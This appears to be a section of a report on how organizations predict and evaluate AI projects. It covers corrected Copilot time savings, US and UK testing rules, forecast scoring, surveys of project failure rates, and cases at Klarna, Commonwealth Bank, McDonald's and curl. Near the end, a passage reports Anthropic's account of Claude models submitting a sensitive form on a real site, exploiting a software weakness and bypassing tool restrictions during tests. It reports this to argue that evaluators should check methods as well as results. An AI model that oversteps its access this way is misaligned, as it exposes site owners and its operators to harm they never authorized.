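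| Task | Diaries, uncorrected | Diaries, corrected | Observed | Accuracy with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 120 | 36 | −4 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 48 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Summarizing research or reports | 96 | 48 | 29 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 | 12 | Less than 1 | 4.3 and 4.0 |

The correction removed 70 percent of the apparent saving on data analysis. Only six people with Copilot and five without it were observed, and their tasks were shorter than many in the diaries, so the minutes aren't directly comparable. The observations can still be used to check the direction of the effect, and they support the diaries on summaries but contradict them on data analysis.

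In the summer of 2024, DWP set out its expectations, which included less time spent on routine tasks and some risk of over-reliance. Its published summary does not give the number of minutes it expected staff to save, so readers cannot tell whether it expected too much or too little. DWP could easily have asked staff to write down forecasts first, as METR did with its developers.

### What official rules require

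OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test *high-impact* AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The tests must reflect expected real-world results. An agency that can't examine the model itself can send it queries and study the answers. Agencies must also compare the system's expected benefits with their existing process, have someone who didn't help develop it review the assessment, and monitor its performance once it is in use. The section on these practices sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of cases, so an agency could comply after testing only 20 cases.

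OMB presumes that AI used to decide on benefits is high-impact, but a letter sorter might not count, because it only chooses which team makes the decision. Agencies have some freedom in classifying their tools. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the government's personnel office advised agencies in August that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning. A policy analyst told Alder that such a tool can still strongly influence who gets the job. Reviewers often miss AI mistakes, so having one is a weak reason to skip testing.

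Small, short pilots approved by the agency's chief AI officer are exempt from the required practices, although agencies should still follow them where they can. People affected by a pilot should be able to opt in or out where possible. This choice protects them but makes the sample less representative. If people with complicated claims stay out, the system's cases will be harder after the pilot than during it.

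The memorandum was still in force in autumn 2026, but compliance was uneven. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies and found that some had met the requirements, others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's new directive largely follows its 2025 version but lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements. Such waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, including OMB's memorandum, which itself allows waivers only with a written justification for the specific system and a yearly review.

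The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is non-binding guidance for departments. Its principles include keeping meaningful human control and managing a system over its whole life.

### Whether people's forecasts improve with practice

A pilot can also test the people who predicted its result. If they give probabilities beforehand, the agency can score their predictions and find out whose judgement to trust next time. The scores may also make them better forecasters, but this is less certain.

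Experiments on AI suggest that feedback helps when it shows people the quantity they are trying to predict, as it did for the trivia players at UC Irvine and most of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants. The developers in METR's study had no feedback on the time they saved, and their estimate hardly changed. Each group practised on one set of tasks, so the results don't show that someone who has learned to predict how well AI sorts letters will be better at judging a proposal for a chatbot.

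General instruction about AI has a weaker record, judging by the consultants' prompting overview. Training in probability looks more promising. In forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies funded in the early 2010s, volunteers who took a short course in probability predicted world events more accurately than those who didn't, and working in teams also helped. But forecasting elections and wars requires different knowledge from forecasting AI performance, so an organization that tries this training should check whether its own scores improve.

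On any subject, the average of several forecasts scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. Its Brier score, where lower is better, equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose three managers give a proposal a 90, 70 and 50 percent chance of success, and it fails. Their scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, an average of 0.52, while their pooled forecast of 70 percent scores 0.49. Pooling helps most when the managers disagree, but it can't correct a mistake they all share, such as a tendency to underestimate AI progress. It therefore helps if managers write down their estimates before they discuss them, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest.

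A pilot can provide feedback much faster than whole projects, since a department that starts ten projects a year gets at most ten results. Staff at the benefits agency could estimate the AI's chance of sorting each of 200 letters correctly before they see its choices. At a minute per letter, this would take each person a little over three hours. The agency can then compare the estimates with the results separately for handwritten letters, standard forms and other types, because staff who see only an overall score might learn that the system is usually right but not where it fails.

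## Records of AI projects that organizations approved

When an organization approves an AI project, it implicitly predicts that the project is worth trying. The outcome is only indirect evidence about that prediction, because few organizations record how likely they thought success was. A high failure rate is a sign of poor judgement only if managers expected a lower one. Suppose a failed project costs £50,000 and a successful one gains £450,000. The organization would then gain on average by approving any proposal with more than a 10 percent chance of success. If it approves ten and eight fail, it still gains £500,000, and its managers may have judged all ten correctly.

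### Abandoned projects

S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in IT and other parts of the business in North America and Europe. Forty-two percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17 percent a year earlier. On average, respondents said their organizations scrapped 46 percent of projects between the proof of concept (a first small test) and broad adoption. According to a later S&P Global report (2025), the survey took place in October and November 2024, before any of today's leading models existed, though people often cite the results as figures for 2025.

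The jump from 17 to 42 percent probably exaggerates the change in how many projects companies abandoned. These figures are the share of companies that abandoned most of their projects, so a small increase in abandoned projects can push many companies over the threshold. If every company had ten projects and went from abandoning five to abandoning six, the share would rise from 0 to 100 percent.

An abandoned project isn't always a mistake, although S&P Global calls these figures project failure rates. A benefits agency that drops a letter sorter after it misdirects four of 20 test letters has lost a day's work and avoided a much larger loss. The survey doesn't separate such cases from projects that organizations dropped after spending heavily.

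The research company Gartner is often cited alongside these surveys, but its best-known figures are forecasts, not counts of failed projects. In July 2024 it predicted that by the end of 2025 organizations would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept. (Generative AI produces text, images or code.) In June 2025 it predicted that they would cancel more than 40 percent of projects with AI agents by the end of 2027. In a Gartner survey from late 2023, 644 people said that an average of 48 percent of their organizations' AI projects reached production.

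### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives. The report gives the share of organizations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool.

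| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent |

The 95 percent includes all organizations without a successful task-specific tool, even the 80 percent that never piloted one. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes research on AI, points out that a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 percent out of 20 percent).

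The corrected figure isn't much more informative. Wiblin infers that the 5 percent comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it about three organizations. Three successes out of 52 are compatible with a true rate of 1 to 16 percent, and three out of the roughly ten that ran a pilot are compatible with 7 to 65 percent. These rates also count organizations rather than pilots, so a company that ran ten pilots and kept one tool counts as a success. The share of pilots that worked could therefore be much lower than a quarter.

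The standard for success was also high. Users or executives had to say that a task-specific tool had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that earned slightly more than it cost might not count. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon for complex systems. They give this definition of success only for task-specific tools, so the two rows of the table are hard to compare.

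Even so, the report's summary states that 95 percent of organizations get "zero return". Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, who read the report several times without finding support for this claim. He notes that a tool the report counts as unsuccessful may still have had some return. Wiblin adds that the report recommends AI agent systems as the solution and came from people who were working on them. That is a reason to be careful with its advice to buy tools from outside suppliers. The interviews still suggest that few of these organizations had seen large benefits from custom tools by mid-2025, but they can't establish a failure rate.

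### Expected and actual returns

*State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a survey by the consultancy ISG, is unusual in comparing returns with what organizations had expected. It found that only one in four initiatives was achieving the expected return on growth. If managers had made median forecasts, which results are equally likely to exceed or miss, about half of the initiatives should have reached them, so expectations seem to have been too high. But only 31 percent of the priority uses were in full production, so many may not have had time to pay off. Some organizations may also set ambitious targets on purpose.

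S&P Global's respondents adopted generative AI faster than they had forecast. Among organizations actively investing in AI, 27 percent now used it throughout the organization, up from 13 percent a year earlier. Many respondents had also expected results to improve as the technology matured, but the share reporting a positive effect on revenue growth fell from 81 to 76 percent. Of those who had invested, 46 percent saw no strong positive effect on any objective. The lower share reporting revenue growth effects doesn't prove that individual projects got worse, because organizations that started later may have had less suitable uses.

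In a much larger survey, *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms about AI's past and future effects. The executives responded between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a digest of the study from America's National Bureau of Economic Research. More than 80 percent of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

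Yotzov and colleagues report that firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. These forecasts are consistent, because producing 0.8 percent more with 0.7 percent fewer workers raises output per worker by about 1.5 percent. Nearly half of the expected gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees in a separate survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

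Researchers can check these forecasts in early 2029. The small past effect doesn't show that the executives are too optimistic, because AI has improved and more firms use it. The survey also doesn't show what they had expected three years earlier, so firms that saw no effect may have predicted that correctly.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 44 percent of respondents said AI was scaling across their organization, up from 38 percent. Patangay's *State of AI Report 2026* (2025), a web page that has evidently been updated since it was first published, gives more results from the same survey, which had 1,719 participants in May and June 2026. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent reported any positive effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. As in the government trials of Copilot, people's own estimates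 of how much AI helps them are a poor basis for judging whether a project pays off. The gap could also be partly due to respondents, particularly in large organizations, who can't tell how AI has affected profit.

### Causes of failure

Many failed projects would have failed even if the AI had done its task perfectly. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a report from the American research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers and identifies five main causes. Organizations misunderstood which problem they needed to solve, lacked suitable data, chose the newest technology where something simpler would do, lacked the infrastructure to run the system, or picked a problem too hard for AI. Only the last is clearly a failure of AI performance.

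ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* gives examples from RAND's report. In one, business leaders ask for an algorithm that sets a product's price, and the technical team builds one that finds the price at which the product sells most, but the leaders needed the price with the greatest profit margin. The project is useless even though the algorithm does its task correctly. In another, an online shop records which links customers click but not which other items were on the screen, so nobody can tell what the customers passed over. In other cases, managers told teams to use AI on data that a few if-then rules could have handled.

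ITPro also repeats a widely quoted estimate that as many as 80 percent of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. RAND took this estimate from other research, not from its interviews. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most of the interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have led them to blame leaders too much. Much of RAND's evidence also concerns models that organizations train on their own data. A department that buys a ready-made language model avoids some of those problems, but it still has to connect the model to its records.

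Challapally and colleagues asked executives and users how often they met various obstacles to expanding AI pilots. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first, and concerns about the quality of the model's output ranked second. The second result fits poorly with their claim that model quality isn't what holds AI back. One lawyer they interviewed kept using ChatGPT for drafting because its results were better than those of the contract analysis tool her firm had spent $50,000 on. The vendor said its tool used the same underlying model. A manager who knew only which model the tool used could not have predicted the difference.

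S&P Global's respondents most often named data privacy (38 percent), security (38 percent) and cost (37 percent) as challenges with generative AI, and 27 percent said a skills shortage was a problem for their AI initiatives. Respondents could name several challenges, and a challenge they named may not have caused any project to fail. These percentages therefore do not measure the share of failures each challenge caused, and neither do the obstacle ratings from Challapally and colleagues.

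The overall failure rate can't be used to judge the AI, because projects also fail for other reasons. Suppose a project pays off only if the AI does the task well enough, the data and software around it work, staff use it, and the benefits exceed the cost. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the project has a 41 percent chance of paying off. The AI's performance would cause only about a third of the failures, and replacing it with a perfect system would raise the project's chance of paying off to 51 percent.

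### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that after a month of use, its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats. Klarna described this as the work of 700 full-time staff. It said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries. It expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

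In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, although many news reports treated this as a failed attempt to replace staff with AI. By November 2025, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

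Klarna had therefore not overestimated how many chats AI could handle. By its own account, its mistake was in how it judged the quality of the service. An average satisfaction score can hide bad results on the minority of chats where a customer has an unusual problem and most needs help. All these figures come from Klarna, which had an interest in presenting itself as a leader in AI before it went public in September 2025.

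In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls to staff by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had not considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

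The bank's own figures should have raised doubts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week, divided among 45 people, is about nine calls per person per working day. To make all 45 jobs unnecessary, each avoided call would have had to save about 50 minutes of staff time, assuming a 37.5-hour week. If the jobs included other work, a reduction in calls was a weak reason to cut them. Even if the AI handled 2,000 calls, staff would have been busier if customers made 3,000 more. The bank's admission concerned its staffing needs, so the reversal provides little evidence about how well the AI answered calls.

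### Ordering at McDonald's

In June 2021 the chief executive of McDonald's said that an AI system was taking drive-through orders at ten restaurants in Chicago. About 85 percent of orders were accurate, and staff had to step in on about a fifth. He warned that going from ten restaurants to 14,000 would be a big leap, because menus, promotions, accents and the weather vary. That October, McDonald's agreed to sell the unit developing the system to IBM to speed up its development and deployment.

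McDonald's test of voice ordering with IBM grew to more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024 the company told restaurant owners that it would end the test by late July, although it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future. By then, customers had posted videos of the system adding items they hadn't asked for.

Of these three companies, McDonald's had the clearest problem with the AI itself. At 85 percent accuracy, about one order in seven is wrong, though that figure would be easier to judge alongside the error rate of staff at the same restaurants, who also mishear customers. The company's initial hopes were too high, but it had foreseen that a result from ten restaurants might not hold elsewhere. It tested the system in about 1 percent of its American restaurants before stopping, which kept the mistake from becoming much more expensive.

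### A use that seemed unsuitable

Documented cases of organizations underestimating AI are harder to find. One comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI's help. Its volunteers were wasting hours on convincing reports of faults that didn't exist. He announced that curl would ban people who sent such reports.

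About four months later, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults that he had found with AI-based tools. The developers fixed about 50 bugs as a result, most of them minor, and Stenberg publicly praised the findings. Until then, in the project's experience, AI had always failed at finding such faults.

The earlier judgement was reasonable given the evidence. Most of the reports came from people who had asked a chatbot for a security flaw and hoped for a reward, while Rogers used specialized tools and understood the results. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports because worthless ones kept arriving. Curl was right not to trust AI-written reports from the public, but it also learned that AI could find real bugs, so a simple yes or no to whether AI can find bugs in curl would have been wrong.

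The developers escaped Gans's abstention trap only because someone outside the project tried the tools without being asked.

### Right results by unacceptable routes

Even the developer of an AI system can fail to foresee what the system will do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it exploited a software weakness or worked around a restriction to get data or to avoid the limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

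Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A test that checks only the final result can count an attempt as a success even when the agent used an unacceptable method. For example, if an official asks an agent for a figure and the agent gets it by bypassing a payment page, the figure may be correct, but the organization is still responsible for how the agent obtained it. The task description therefore has to include unacceptable methods, and graders have to check the agent's actions as well as its answer.

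Rare violations can make a project a net loss, just as a few misdirected urgent letters could at the benefits agency. An organization can't estimate that loss from Anthropic's cases, because they list incidents without the number of tasks needed to calculate a rate. The cases do show that a developer who knows far more about a model than any customer can miss a kind of failure until it happens.

### Unreported failures and rejected proposals

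These cases became public for reasons unrelated to how typical they are. Klarna promoted its assistant, a union challenged Commonwealth Bank, McDonald's customers filmed their orders, and Anthropic published its findings. If a document checker fails inside an insurance company, nobody outside may hear of it. Companies may also hide successes so that competitors don't copy them. Surveys cover more organizations but have a similar problem, because people decide whether to take part and how to describe their own projects. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the organizations willing to talk to them may differ from the rest.

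Even a complete record of approved projects would leave out the rejected ones. Suppose managers approve 40 of 100 proposals, and 28 succeed. Their success rate is 70 percent, but measuring how well they distinguish good proposals from bad ones would also require knowing how many of the other 60 would have succeeded.

| Rejected proposals that would have succeeded | AUROC of the managers' decisions |
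|---|---|
| 6 of 60 | 0.82 |
| 42 of 60 | 0.50 |
| 54 of 60 | 0.34 |

In the first row, the managers are good judges. In the second, choosing 40 proposals at random would have worked just as well, and in the third, the managers would have done better by reversing their decisions. The organization's records are the same in all three cases. It could find out which case applies by running small pilots of a random sample of the rejected proposals, which would also identify any that newer AI systems have made feasible.
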